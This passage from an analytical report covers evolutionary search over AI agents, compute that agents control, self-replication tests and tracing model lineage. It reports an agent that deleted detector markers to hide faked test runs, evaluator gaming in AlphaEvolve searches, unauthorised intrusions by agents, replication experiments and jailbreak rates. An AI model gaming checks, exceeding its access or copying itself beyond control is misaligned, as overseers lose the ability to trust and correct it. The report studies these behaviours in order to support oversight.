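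In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs, which accepted two and four rewrites, also improved the grade. The final agent from the main run matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search.

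A more demanding test is whether evolved agents are also better at producing further improvements. The researchers put an evolved agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built one. Over three runs of each, the average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. With so few runs, the result doesn't settle whether self-improvement accelerates.

The same method works on plain text. In prompt evolution, a language model rewrites an agent's instructions and the search keeps the versions that score best. Srikanth and colleagues cite GEPA, a system whose developers found that prompt evolution can outperform reinforcement learning. Prompt evolution needs no access to a model's weights, so a small company could use it on a model it rents.

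### Which results people actually use

Google has put several of AlphaEvolve's results into production. One is a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another made a key calculation in Gemini 23% faster and cut the model's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also proposed a simplified circuit, which engineers checked for correctness and then built into a coming generation of Google's AI chips.

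A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing chips. The system had cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to customers, who write their own scoring function and can deploy the result directly.

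The self-rewriting agents have not progressed as far. Zhang and colleagues did not deploy theirs. Srikanth and colleagues describe their evolved agents as complex and hard to interpret, with parts that may do nothing, and expect this to make the agents harder to fit into a product.

Most production results make something faster or cheaper without changing what it does. A quicker matrix multiplication should leave Gemini's answers essentially the same, and engineers can check that it does. Such results provide little evidence about whether selection is shaping how AI systems behave, though they make it cheaper to train more of them. Klarna's better model is one exception. Google DeepMind also lists safety measures for advanced AI models among AlphaEvolve's uses, but gives no figures. Prompt evolution affects behaviour more directly, but no developer appears to publish how many of its prompts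 came from a search.

Even when a search changes behaviour, that change belongs in the transmission term of a Price equation for released agents, not the selection term, because the rejected variants are never released.

### Breeding, or a step away from it?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry treat the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, because the search improves the agents' ability to rewrite themselves as well as their benchmark scores. Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks, and that the scores largely determine which agents reproduce. No agent copies itself outside the experiment. He contrasts the system with Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without any goal set by people. Tierra produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites.

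Boudry is right about the Darwin Gödel Machine as it stands, because people set the criteria, wrote the rules for copying and can delete the entire archive. But "edging closer" is a claim about a trend, and testing it means looking at which parts of the process people still hold fixed.

| System | What the search can change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | The evaluator and the rules for keeping programs |
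| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code | The benchmarks, the choice of parents and the archive rules |
| Hyperagents | An agent's code and its procedure for improving itself | The evaluation and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code, including how it searches | The grade and the rule that the best-graded agent becomes the parent |

Researchers have been handing more of the process over to the systems. In early tests, the *Hyperagents* team let the system also improve how it chose parents. In other work, the evaluator changes too. *RSI-Anything* (2026) describes RLAnything, a system that jointly adjusts a model, the reward model that scores it, and the environment in which it trains. Srikanth and colleagues cite another system in which evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score.

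Boudry's reply is weaker for these systems. If people still judge the final result by a fixed test they chose, they remain breeders, though less attentive ones. But if the evaluator can drift and there is no outside test, it would be hard to say what they are breeding for.

The use of evolutionary search is therefore a poor early indicator on its own. A company could run thousands of searches for faster code and get what it wanted each time. The share of searches that can alter their own evaluators would be a better indicator, especially if the results affect how an AI system treats its users.

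### High scores for the wrong reason

Choosing a benchmark does not determine which traits will score well on it. Zhang and colleagues found this when using the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in their agents. With very long inputs, the underlying model sometimes wrote that it had run a test, and even made up the output, without running anything. The researchers wrote a detector that used special markers in the agent's logs to identify these false reports, and scored agents on how well they avoided the fault.

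One agent reached the maximum score of 2 after only two changes in its lineage. It had removed the markers, so the detector found nothing, but the underlying fault remained. Its instructions were to leave the markers alone, and the researchers had hidden the detector's code. Another agent scored 1.67 by somewhat reducing the false reports. A search that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have selected the one that had removed the markers.

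People noticed because they read the change. Boudry could fairly say that this was still breeding, but the people doing it were about to get a result they did not want.

Google DeepMind researchers had similar trouble when they used AlphaEvolve to search about 2,500 designs for a monitor that detects misuse of AI models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that surprising ways of scoring well were common in their work with AlphaEvolve. In one related search, crashing the system under test counted as a success until the researchers corrected the scoring. Some designs also scored well by chance and then improved less than expected on new data. The researchers recommend tracking measures that the search is not optimizing.

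In the final stages, the best programs also contained odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because a prompt asked the model for crazy ideas. If so, the comments came from the way the search produced variants, and their presence is not evidence that they helped a program survive.

An unscored trait can also improve. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often their agents produced code that ran faster in an isolated test but lost the gain in real use. The outer loop never measured this failure, yet its rate fell from 55% of 38 cases with the original agent to 32% with the final one. The rate for the human-built agent was 39%. One plausible cause of the fall is that grading used hidden data, so agents gained less from overfitting to the visible score. Another is a line that the search added to the prompts, reminding the model that its work would be checked with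 a hidden test. The sample is small, so part of the fall may be due to chance.

The final AIDE² agent also has a rule that is supposed to stop it from picking solutions that scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule on past runs, they found that it had not changed any of the agent's choices. Any descendant might still inherit this useless rule. The presence of a feature in the winning agent is therefore weak evidence that the feature helped it win.

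### More search, wrong target

Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to ask how much faster evolution becomes when the evolving system can learn and search, and what happens if its evaluator is wrong. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and only one of them succeeds in a given generation. The first action succeeds with probability *p*. Everyone faces the same conditions, so a lineage in which all members chose the same action would eventually die out. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if a fraction *p* of its members choose the first action. If a fraction *f* choose it instead, the lineage loses this much growth per generation:

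$$R_p(f)=p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Lo and Zhao then let *p* change from 0.4 to 0.6. At first, only one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still use the old behaviour. The researchers compare three ways of adapting:

- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage. The population adapts only as the rare, well-adapted lineage outgrows the other.
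- In Lamarckian evolution, members of the other lineage also learn. Each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap to the best behaviour and passes the improvement on.
- In agent-directed evolution, they also generate variants before learning. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator keeps the best.

Reducing the population's lost growth to 1% of its starting value takes about 145 generations with Darwinian evolution and 22 with Lamarckian evolution. Agent-directed evolution takes 6.2 generations with one variant each time and 3.9 with ten. In this example, though, Darwinian evolution would be faster than Lamarckian evolution in the long run if learning closed less than about 8% of the gap per generation.

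The most important result for judging whether people are losing control is a theorem about a faulty evaluator. Suppose the evaluator rewards closeness to the wrong value, *p̃*, and search and learning also move towards it. The agents approach *p̃* as quickly as they would have approached the right target, and extra variants get them there sooner. But their true loss settles at *R*ₚ(*p̃*) instead of zero, and further search does not reduce it. Anyone who looked only at the evaluator's scores would see steady progress.

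For example, suppose the right value is 0.6 but the evaluator aims for 0.65. The agents close 90% of the distance to 0.65 in about six generations with one variant per generation, or about four with ten. After that, they lose about 0.5% of growth per generation. A lineage that had the right behaviour all along can still win, because selection in this model acts on real outcomes rather than the evaluator's scores. But its advantage is only about 0.5% per generation, so starting from one in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,700 generations to catch up. If no such lineage existed, the error would never go away.

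A smaller error does less harm, but selection takes longer to correct it. This is a reason not to rely on the market to remove small faults from AI agents, particularly if all developers use the same benchmark and every remaining lineage has the fault.

The theorem assumes that the target stays wrong, but in practice people can correct an evaluator as soon as they notice a problem, as the Google DeepMind researchers did. It also assumes that every variant moves towards the target, which overstates how effective the search is, because many real variants make things worse. Still, the theorem captures the central problem, which is that noticing a wrong target late does more harm when the search is stronger.

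More search is much less worrying when the evaluator captures the whole goal. Lo and Zhao mention OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, about 10,000 agents working together reached it in about 88 hours. They then spent another 17 hours formalizing the proof and verifying it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Passing such a check is nearly all that matters for a proof, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether a chatbot gives good advice.

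### What to count

Four measures would show how far evolutionary search is reducing human control. Developers hold most of the data.

One indicator is **the share of shipped components that a search found**. A developer would keep a register of which components in each release, such as prompts, reward functions, data filters and low-level code, came from a search. The register should separate components that affect behaviour from those that affect only speed or cost. Suppose a company ships 200 components in a quarter, of which 50 affect behaviour. A search found 30 of the 200, or 15%, but only three of the 50, or 6%. The 6% is more relevant to selection, but it can still mislead, because one of the three might be the system prompt of the company's main chatbot, which affects almost every conversation. Weighting components by use would help correct for this.

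The user of a search normally provides the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes of AlphaEvolve. The register should record whether a person, a model or another search wrote the scoring rule, and which traits the author expected it to reward. A human author is only limited reassurance, since people wrote the detector that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent evaded.

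**Whether the system may change the evaluator.** The evaluator here includes everything it reads, such as logs and test files. The agent that evaded the detector did so without changing the detector's code. The final AIDE² agent fixed a scoring script that had been marking every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The fix appears sensible, but it means that the agent's code could alter how its own test ran. An auditor could rescore the winning agents with a clean copy of the evaluator on a machine the search cannot reach. A large difference between the two scores would be a reason to inspect the code.

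**The number of generations between human reviews** is best measured by counting the inherited changes since a person last read them. Counting every variant would exaggerate the figure, because most variants leave no descendants. AIDE² tested 99 rewrites, but its final agent was only seven accepted changes away from the original. Even a small number can be too many, since the agent that disabled the detector did so after only two inherited changes.

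Automated reviews should be counted separately. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a search in which a second agent rejects programs that exploit the evaluator. The second agent may catch many problems, but somebody has to check it too. Some agents also make changes that take effect before a person could read them. Live-SWE-Agent, for example, changes its own tools while it works on a task.

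Outsiders can calculate some of these figures for academic systems. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, along with the full family tree of its agents and their changes. Only Google could supply the figures for AlphaEvolve's work inside the company.

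## Computing power controlled by agents

Every new version of an agent, whether produced by a person or an evolutionary search, needs a computer to run on. Whoever controls computing power (compute) therefore decides how many copies of each version exist. Some agents can already spend money on compute, and researchers have tested whether AI models can take it without permission.

### Four grades of control

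1. An agent uses compute that a person assigned to it, such as a programmer's laptop.
2. It divides a fixed allowance among tasks or helper agents.
3. It buys more without asking, up to a budget that a person set and can cut.
4. It holds compute that no person can withdraw in practice.

In the first two grades, a person fixes the total computing power. A coordinating agent at grade two can temporarily shift some of it from one helper to another, but the total doesn't grow, and it goes back to its owner when the job ends.

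From grade three, success can compound. An agent that earns 10% more than it costs to run and spends the surplus on more copies of itself doubles in number in about seven rounds, unless it reaches its budget limit first. If the owner then raises the budget of any agent that makes money, profit determines which traits spread, without anyone having to examine them. At grade four, agents have no budget limit, and people can no longer end a lineage by switching it off. For these reasons, only grades three and four bear strongly on selection.

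To measure the share of compute at each grade, divide all the compute that agents use into blocks. Block *j* has *x*ⱼ chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and belongs to grade *g*ⱼ. The share at grade *g* is

$$K_g=\frac{\sum_{j:\,g_j=g}x_j}{\sum_j x_j}$$

Suppose the agents in some country use a million chip-hours in a month, with 780,000 (78%) at grade one, 169,000 (16.9%) at grade two, 50,000 (5%) at grade three and 1,000 (0.1%) at grade four. If 45,000 of the grade-three hours went on weather forecasts for customers, only the other 5,000 ran further copies of the agents that bought them. The share that matters most for selection is then at most 0.6%, counting those 5,000 hours and the 1,000 at grade four.

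A low share can also be misleading if it is growing fast. If the grade-four hours doubled every month while all other use grew by 5% a month, *K*₄ would rise from 0.1% to 39% in ten months.

Formal permissions are a poor basis for grading, because an owner may have the right to stop an agent without knowing where all its copies run. An auditor could instead test the owner's control by ordering the shutdown of a random sample of agents and measuring how much of their compute is still running an hour later. Compute that keeps running despite repeated attempts to shut it down belongs in grade four, regardless of the contract's terms.

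### Agents with wallets and budgets

Grade three is spreading. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that increasingly pay for data and computation through x402 and AP2, two protocols for payments by software. In the paper's design, the owner issues a mandate with a spending limit, and a program on a blockchain enforces the limit even if the agent tries to exceed it. Agents with separate wallets leave much of their money unused, and pooling the money reduced the idle amount by 52–77% in the paper's experiments. Counting agents' wallets or the money in them would therefore overstate how much compute agents buy.

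*AESP* (2026) proposes a payment protocol and gives the example of an agent that rents cloud capacity as prices change. A person sets daily, weekly and monthly limits, can freeze spending in an emergency, and must confirm any budget increase with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and proposes agents that pay their own running costs without human intervention. It argues that agents otherwise "remain dependent on human sponsors". Its design also allows daily limits and required approvals, so such an agent could be at grade three or four, depending on whether anyone can still freeze its account. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) calls this balance "bounded autonomy" and considers it the decisive design question.

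These are designs, and there appear to be no public figures on how many chip-hours agents buy or how many of those hours are used to run copies of the agent that bought them. Payment companies could supply some of this data, and cloud providers could supply more from their customer records.

### Agents on other people's computers

Agents have also entered computers without authorization. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. METR investigated the incident, and Lo and Zhao cite it in their discussion of how AI systems evade control.

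Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three after using agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations. The search missed some transcripts in which Claude had internet access. These contained the fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic did not identify until August. A rising count of such cases may therefore reflect better searching.

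To reach grade four, an agent must run itself or its successors on a machine and continue after people try to remove it. Unauthorised access alone does not meet this standard. An agent that only reads files on somebody's server has nowhere new to run copies, and its developer can usually still stop it. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a university prototype that comes closer, a computer virus that runs AI models on the machines it infects. The virus needs no account with an AI company, though its makers built it as an experiment.

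### Anthropic's replication tests

In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small AI models may be months away from being able to copy themselves between household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

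*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes how researchers linked 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, to test whether cheap hardware could run a useful model. Together, the boxes ran a model with 26 billion parameters at 0.39 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer would take almost 13 minutes. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report by 量子位, points out that people set up the boxes by hand.

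Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a model could use unfamiliar machines. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

Only GLM-5.2 (a much larger open-weight model) and stronger models completed the whole process, and only in simplified tests. GLM-5.2 had to spread a model across eight emulated devices (software imitations of real ones) on a closed network. It reached all eight in four of the five trials and seven in the other.

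The researchers made the task considerably easier for GLM-5.2 by leaving access control off, so they treat the results as an upper bound. GLM-5.2 was also spreading a separate model with 8 billion parameters rather than copying itself, so this was not self-replication in the strict sense. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which cheap devices could more plausibly run, completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Saxton quotes the researchers as concluding, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

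量子位 reports that when each generation passed its debugging notes to the next, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% to as much as 84%. If replicators carried such notes, the notes would vary, offspring would inherit them, and copies with better notes would spread faster. The population would then meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, even if every copy had identical weights.

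Zhou and Freeman extrapolate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that leading models could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep agents running. In related tests by Palisade Research on computers with security holes, the success rate for self-replication rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

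### Helpfulness as insurance

If agents gained compute of their own, they would depend less on people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Lo and Zhao, examines when dependence on people gives AI systems an evolutionary reason to be helpful. In the paper, each member of the AI population, called an "instance", is a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a lineage grows by getting more compute.

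In this model, an aligned instance uses a share *c* of its resources to serve people and the rest to copy itself, while a self-directed instance uses everything for copying. In each generation, a shock such as a hardware failure or a coordinated shutdown occurs with probability *p*. It hits all instances of a lineage at once because they share weights and infrastructure. People then restore each aligned instance with probability *s* and each self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. A restored instance has *h*_H offspring because of human help, and every instance, restored or not, has *h*_A offspring through its own ability to recover.

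Helping people works as insurance. Suppose *p* is 0.02 and *c* is 0.10, people restore only aligned instances, and no lineage can restore itself. A lineage that never helps anyone grows fastest in normal times, but the first shock wipes it out. If a fifth of its instances help people, it loses 2% of its offspring in each normal generation and has something to rebuild from after a shock. A fifth is also the best share in this example. In general, when people restore aligned instances more often than self-directed ones, the share that selection favours is

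$$f^*=\frac{p}{c}-\frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1}-\frac{(1-p)\,h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The other two reduce it, because lineages need to earn less protection if people restore self-directed instances by mistake or if instances can restore themselves.

Two limits follow. Selection favours some alignment only if people's accuracy is above *s*_min or, equivalently, if the ratio of self-restoration to human restoration is below *h*_max:

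$$s_{\min}=\frac{(1-p)\,c\,(1+h_A/h_H)+p}{(1-p)\,c+2p}$$

$$h_{\max}=\frac{(2s-1)\,p}{(1-p)\,c}-(1-s)$$

With the same *p* and *c* and no self-restoration, people have to be right more than 85.5% of the time. If instances can restore themselves at a tenth of the human rate, the minimum accuracy rises to 92.6%. At about 20% of the human rate, even perfect accuracy is not enough. Agents could therefore lose this incentive without controlling most of the world's compute.

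Lo and Zhao say that the parameters are hard to estimate and that the limits are theoretical conditions, not forecasts. An investigator could try to approximate them with these quantities:

| Symbol | What could stand for it |
|---|---|
| *p* | Share of release cycles in which an outage, recall or shutdown hits a whole lineage |
| *c* | Share of agents' resources that goes on serving people and not on further copies |
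| *s* | How reliably people restore systems that an independent audit rates as helpful and leave the others off |
| *h*_H | Copies that people restart for each failed copy they choose to restore |
| *h*_A | Copies that return for each failed one without human help |

The accuracy *s* is the least realistic part of the model. After an outage, a cloud company will normally restart everything it can, whether or not it is helpful. In the model, selection does not favour alignment when helpful and unhelpful systems are treated equally.

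People are more selective about agents in ordinary times, when they pay for some and drop others, than when restoring them after a disaster. The model represents this with a reward *B*, the extra copying that people's support makes possible, as a fraction of an instance's normal copying. Selection favours full alignment if (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. If people judge agents with 90% accuracy (*s* = 0.9) and full alignment reduces copying by 10% (*c* = 0.1), a reward of 12.5% is enough. Ordinary purchasing could therefore influence selection more than restoration after disasters, but only if customers can tell good advice from flattery.

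Alignment can disappear as the AI population grows. If people can restore only a fixed total amount of compute, a larger population has to share it. A lineage that at first restores its own compute at 5% of the rate at which people restore it would pass the 20% limit once the population had grown just over fourfold, even if the lineage gained no new ability. Some repairs are an exception because one software patch can serve every copy.

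Lineages can also use resources to restore themselves. In the model, once this protects them more than helping people does for the same resources, the share of alignment that selection favours drops abruptly to zero. An observer who waited for helpfulness to decline gradually might get no warning, so tracking self-restoration directly would be better.

Lo and Zhao find that withdrawing compute from systems that fail a test can backfire if the penalty is harsh. In one example, being helpful reduces an instance's copying by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%, and escaping human control reduces it by 20%. The test wrongly fails one helpful instance in ten, while fakers and escapers avoid the penalty completely. Helpful instances do best if the penalty cuts copying by between about 12% and 56%. With a harsher penalty, false alarms reduce their copying so much that the fakers outgrow them.

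### How easily people could cut agents off

For nearly all agents today, *h*_A is probably close to zero. Most AI compute is in data centres whose owners meter its use and can disconnect a customer. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts say that moving the hundreds of gigabytes in a large model across a monitored network would probably create suspicious traffic. One says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself.

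Household devices have no central off switch, but they offer very little compute. At its peak, the Kimwolf botnet was a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. If each copy of a model ran across 15 devices, a replicator could run about 133,000 copies. 量子位 estimates that the devices' combined capacity equals only about 40 H100s, a type of AI chip that large data centres use by the tens of thousands. That many copies would be a substantial feral population, but they would barely change *K*₄.

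The objection is therefore right about how much compute agents could control but weaker on how long they could keep it. People might never remove every copy, and a replicator that doubled every few days would go through generations much faster than companies release models. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants people to secure their devices but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

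Someone who misuses a downloaded copy of an open-weight model has no account that the developer could close. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed on Claude models with safeguards, though Anthropic published the study and competes with GLM's developer. Whoever owns the hardware can still turn off a downloaded copy, and a model of this size needs far more powerful hardware than a TV box.

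The forum post *Personality self-replicators* points out that text files of around 50 kilobytes define OpenClaw and similar agents. These files are millions of times smaller than a large model's weights, so a network monitor looking for huge transfers would miss them. But an agent that copies only its text files still needs a model to run on, and if it rents one, the provider can cut it off.

Most agents today seem to be either easy to copy or independent of a provider, but medium-sized models are coming closer to being both. The Decoder reports that in one Palisade test, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India and left a working copy in each. Anyone trying to shut it down would have had to deal with several legal systems.

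Concentration also has a drawback, because an agent inside an AI company can reach far more compute than a botnet could supply. Wiblin, summarising METR's work, writes that rogue AIs acting inside an AI company are no longer a purely theoretical concern. David Rein, who tested Anthropic's defences from inside the company, agreed but found the models comically bad at some of the steps. Monitoring only for stolen weights would miss an agent that stayed on the company's systems and used spare capacity. The company could catch it by comparing metered use with approved jobs. If the meters record a million chip-hours and the approved jobs account for 998,000, the company should investigate the other 2,000.

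## Tracing which model descends from which

A meter can show that an unapproved program is using 2,000 chip-hours, but not which model the program came from. To find that out, an investigator needs a family tree, a record of which systems were made from which others. Researchers also need this record to apply the Price equation, which requires matching offspring with their parents.

### What counts as descent

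Most studies define descent as inheriting weights from another model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), for example, counts a model as derived if somebody made it from a base model by further training or by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, and counts a model trained from scratch as unrelated. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model except the first has exactly one parent and that no intermediate model is missing from the data.

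Real AI systems often violate these assumptions. An animal gets about half its genes from each of two parents, but a merged model can have three or more parents in any proportions, and the proportions can differ from layer to layer. Models can also be merged across generations. In every run of an experiment by Gilestro, merging a model with its own ancestor worked better than merging it with a contemporary. Systems can also descend from others through distillation or agent templates without inheriting any weights.

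A broader definition is more useful for studying selection. System B descends from system A if B's maker used A's weights, outputs, prompts or code to build B, so that a different A could have led to a different B. The tree should record which of these passed along each link. Almost every new model's training data includes some machine-written text from the web, so a link through outputs should count only if a developer deliberately trained on the outputs of an identifiable model.

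| New system | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Quantized copy | The same model in another format, unless tests find that its traits changed |
| Fine-tune | A new member of its parent's lineage, which starts a branch once others build on it |
| Merge | One child, with a share of its descent from each parent |
| Distilled model | A child of its teacher through outputs, and of any model it started from through weights |
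| Same model, new system prompt | The same model but a new agent |
| Same template, new model | A continuing line of templates that has switched to another line of models |
| New version trained from scratch | A new root for weights, even if data and designs carry over |

If every fine-tune counted as a new lineage, most lineages would have a single member and no meaningful growth rate. The system prompt must be treated separately because it can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. In the arithmetic market, every agent ran the same model, so a tree of models would have had only one entry, however far accuracy fell.

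### Family trees on Hugging Face

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can state which model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these statements to build family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. They collected each model's documentation page, or model card, and its metadata, which includes tags for its parent, licence, languages and task. A Granite 3.1 model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. It had eighteen children, but only two of those had children of their own. Some other lines of descent were nearly 40 generations deep.

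The researchers treated each model's metadata as its DNA and measured how much the terms in two models' metadata overlapped, giving more weight to rare terms. Related models were more alike than random pairs. But two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. If the changes were random, siblings would be less alike than a parent and child, because siblings are separated by two rounds of changes instead of one. Fine-tuning therefore seems to move the recorded traits in shared directions.

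Some of that direction may come from the documentation, because software fills in part of it. About 30% of derivative models' cards contain phrases such as "automatically generated". Large families also dominate the comparison, since a model with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs of siblings.

Licences changed in 15% of 320,065 recorded inheritances. Most changes were from restrictive company licences, such as Google's Gemma licence, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0, sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's terms. A single ordering of the 20 most common licences accounts for 84% of the changes. Models also drifted from supporting many languages towards supporting only English, and the model cards of child models were about half as long as those of their parents.

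Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures or developers' habits drive these trends. In the Price equation, however, a change of licence between parent and child belongs to the transmission term. The selection term would depend on whether models with permissive licences have more offspring, which has to be measured separately. Uploaders who pick a familiar licence without reading the parent's would also produce this drift, even without selection among models.

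Cebrian (2026) used the same data in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* to measure the inheritance of one trait, the ability to work with images. Among fine-tunes of text-generating models, 0.2% were tagged as having this ability, compared with 66% among fine-tunes of models that already had it. Three parent models accounted for 49% of the recorded fine-tuning links between image-capable models. Any quirks of those three models could have spread with this ability, even if the quirks did nothing to attract users.

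In a larger successor study, *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) retrieved records for 2,556,240 models on February 3 and found a usable parent link for 750,495 of them, or 29%. The other 71% include both base models and descendants whose makers left the parent field blank. Some important links are also missing, such as the one from Alibaba's Qwen2 to Qwen3.

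*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed about 800,000 models and found that 60% had no model card or an uninformative one. Even the informative cards often named only the root of the model's family. A manual check of 500 informative cards suggested that fewer than half named the direct parent. By that estimate, only about a fifth of all the models had a documented direct parent.

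### Testing parentage without records

When the documents are missing or disputed, investigators can compare the models themselves. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a statistical pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE correlated at 0.927 with the pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) cite this dispute as a reason for a public tool that anyone can rerun.

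Their tool combines that pattern with three other signals and reads only a small sample of each model's weights. It found the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and made no false matches in 107 wrong pairings. With so few pairings, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%.

The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merge. Let *y* be a sample of the merged model's weights, *x*₀ the same sample from the shared base model, and *x*ᵢ the sample from candidate parent *i*. Then

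$$y-x_0\approx\sum_i\beta_i\,(x_i-x_0)$$

where *β*ᵢ is the contribution of parent *i*. Subtracting the base matters because fine-tunes of one model have almost identical weights, while their differences from the base usually point in unrelated directions. For a merge whose published proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It needs the right candidates, though. When the list for another model included grandparents but not the true parent, the fit assigned 44% to one grandparent.

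Similarity alone cannot establish which of two models came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) infers which model descends from the other by comparing both with a third model from the same family. Suppose P is the parent of A and W, and fine-tuning moved their weights equally far in unrelated directions. From P, the directions to A and W are 90° apart. From A, the directions to P and W are only 45° apart, because moving from A to W means moving partly back towards P. Of the two models being compared, the one with the wider angle is therefore probably the parent.

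On 176 language models, this rule identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions, compared with 74–77% for two older methods. Averaging over every available third model raised the figure to 99.4%. Distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings was harder, with an accuracy of 82.4%, and each such mistake can add or remove a generation. The answers used for scoring came from Hugging Face metadata, so some may also be wrong.

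If the weights are secret, an auditor has to rely on outputs. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use 40 multiple-choice questions that the suspected ancestor gets wrong in ways unrelated models rarely do, and check whether the suspected descendant makes the same mistakes. At a threshold that flags 1% of unrelated pairs, their method detected 87.8% of related pairs, while four older methods detected 7% to 19%. It detected 93.5% in a separate test that varied system prompts and other deployment settings, which supports recording a new prompt as a new agent on the same model.

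In another study, Li and colleagues found that one of the older methods did much better, detecting 91% of related pairs with one false match in 2,400. The format of the questions probably explains much of the gap. In the Stemma comparison, the ancestor often received the questions in plain text while the suspect received them in a chat format. When both received plain text, the best older method detected 81.6%. A published error rate may therefore not hold for an auditor who formats the questions differently.

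Even a false-match rate of one in 2,400 is too high for a blind search, because comparing one unknown model with all 61,386 base models in the network that Wei and colleagues built would produce about 26 false matches. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of candidates that should contain every true relative with a chosen level of confidence, which also suits merged models. A first pass that takes little compute could narrow the search. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often models produce each possible single-token answer, and its nearest match was in the right family for 59.5% of 163 models, against 18.4% by chance.

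These tests can fail in several ways. Distillation leaves no trace in the weights. Adding layers can also hide a parent, as it did when Bin Adil and Aamir tested a model that had been expanded from 32 layers to 48. Deliberately rearranging the weights can disrupt three of their tool's four signals. The Stemma questions come mainly from one public set, so a developer could train a model to answer them differently. Inferred trees will therefore be least reliable where someone has a reason to hide a model's origin.

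Hugging Face is in the best position to collect this evidence. At two minutes per model, a hundred machines could sample all 2.9 million models in about 40 days. But the tool's reference database has only 37 base models, so it would miss many ancestors.

### What a tree adds to the indicators

With a tree, an investigator can count **active lineages**, such as those with a member that somebody has deployed or built on in the past 90 days. The investigator has to choose in advance where each lineage begins. Base models or named branches make better starting points than connected groups, because merges join families so thoroughly that 43.7% of the models in the 2026 network belong to one connected group.

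The number of lineages can hide how few of them matter. Using the population shares *q*ᵢ from the Price equation, **concentration** can be expressed as an effective number of lineages:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}$$

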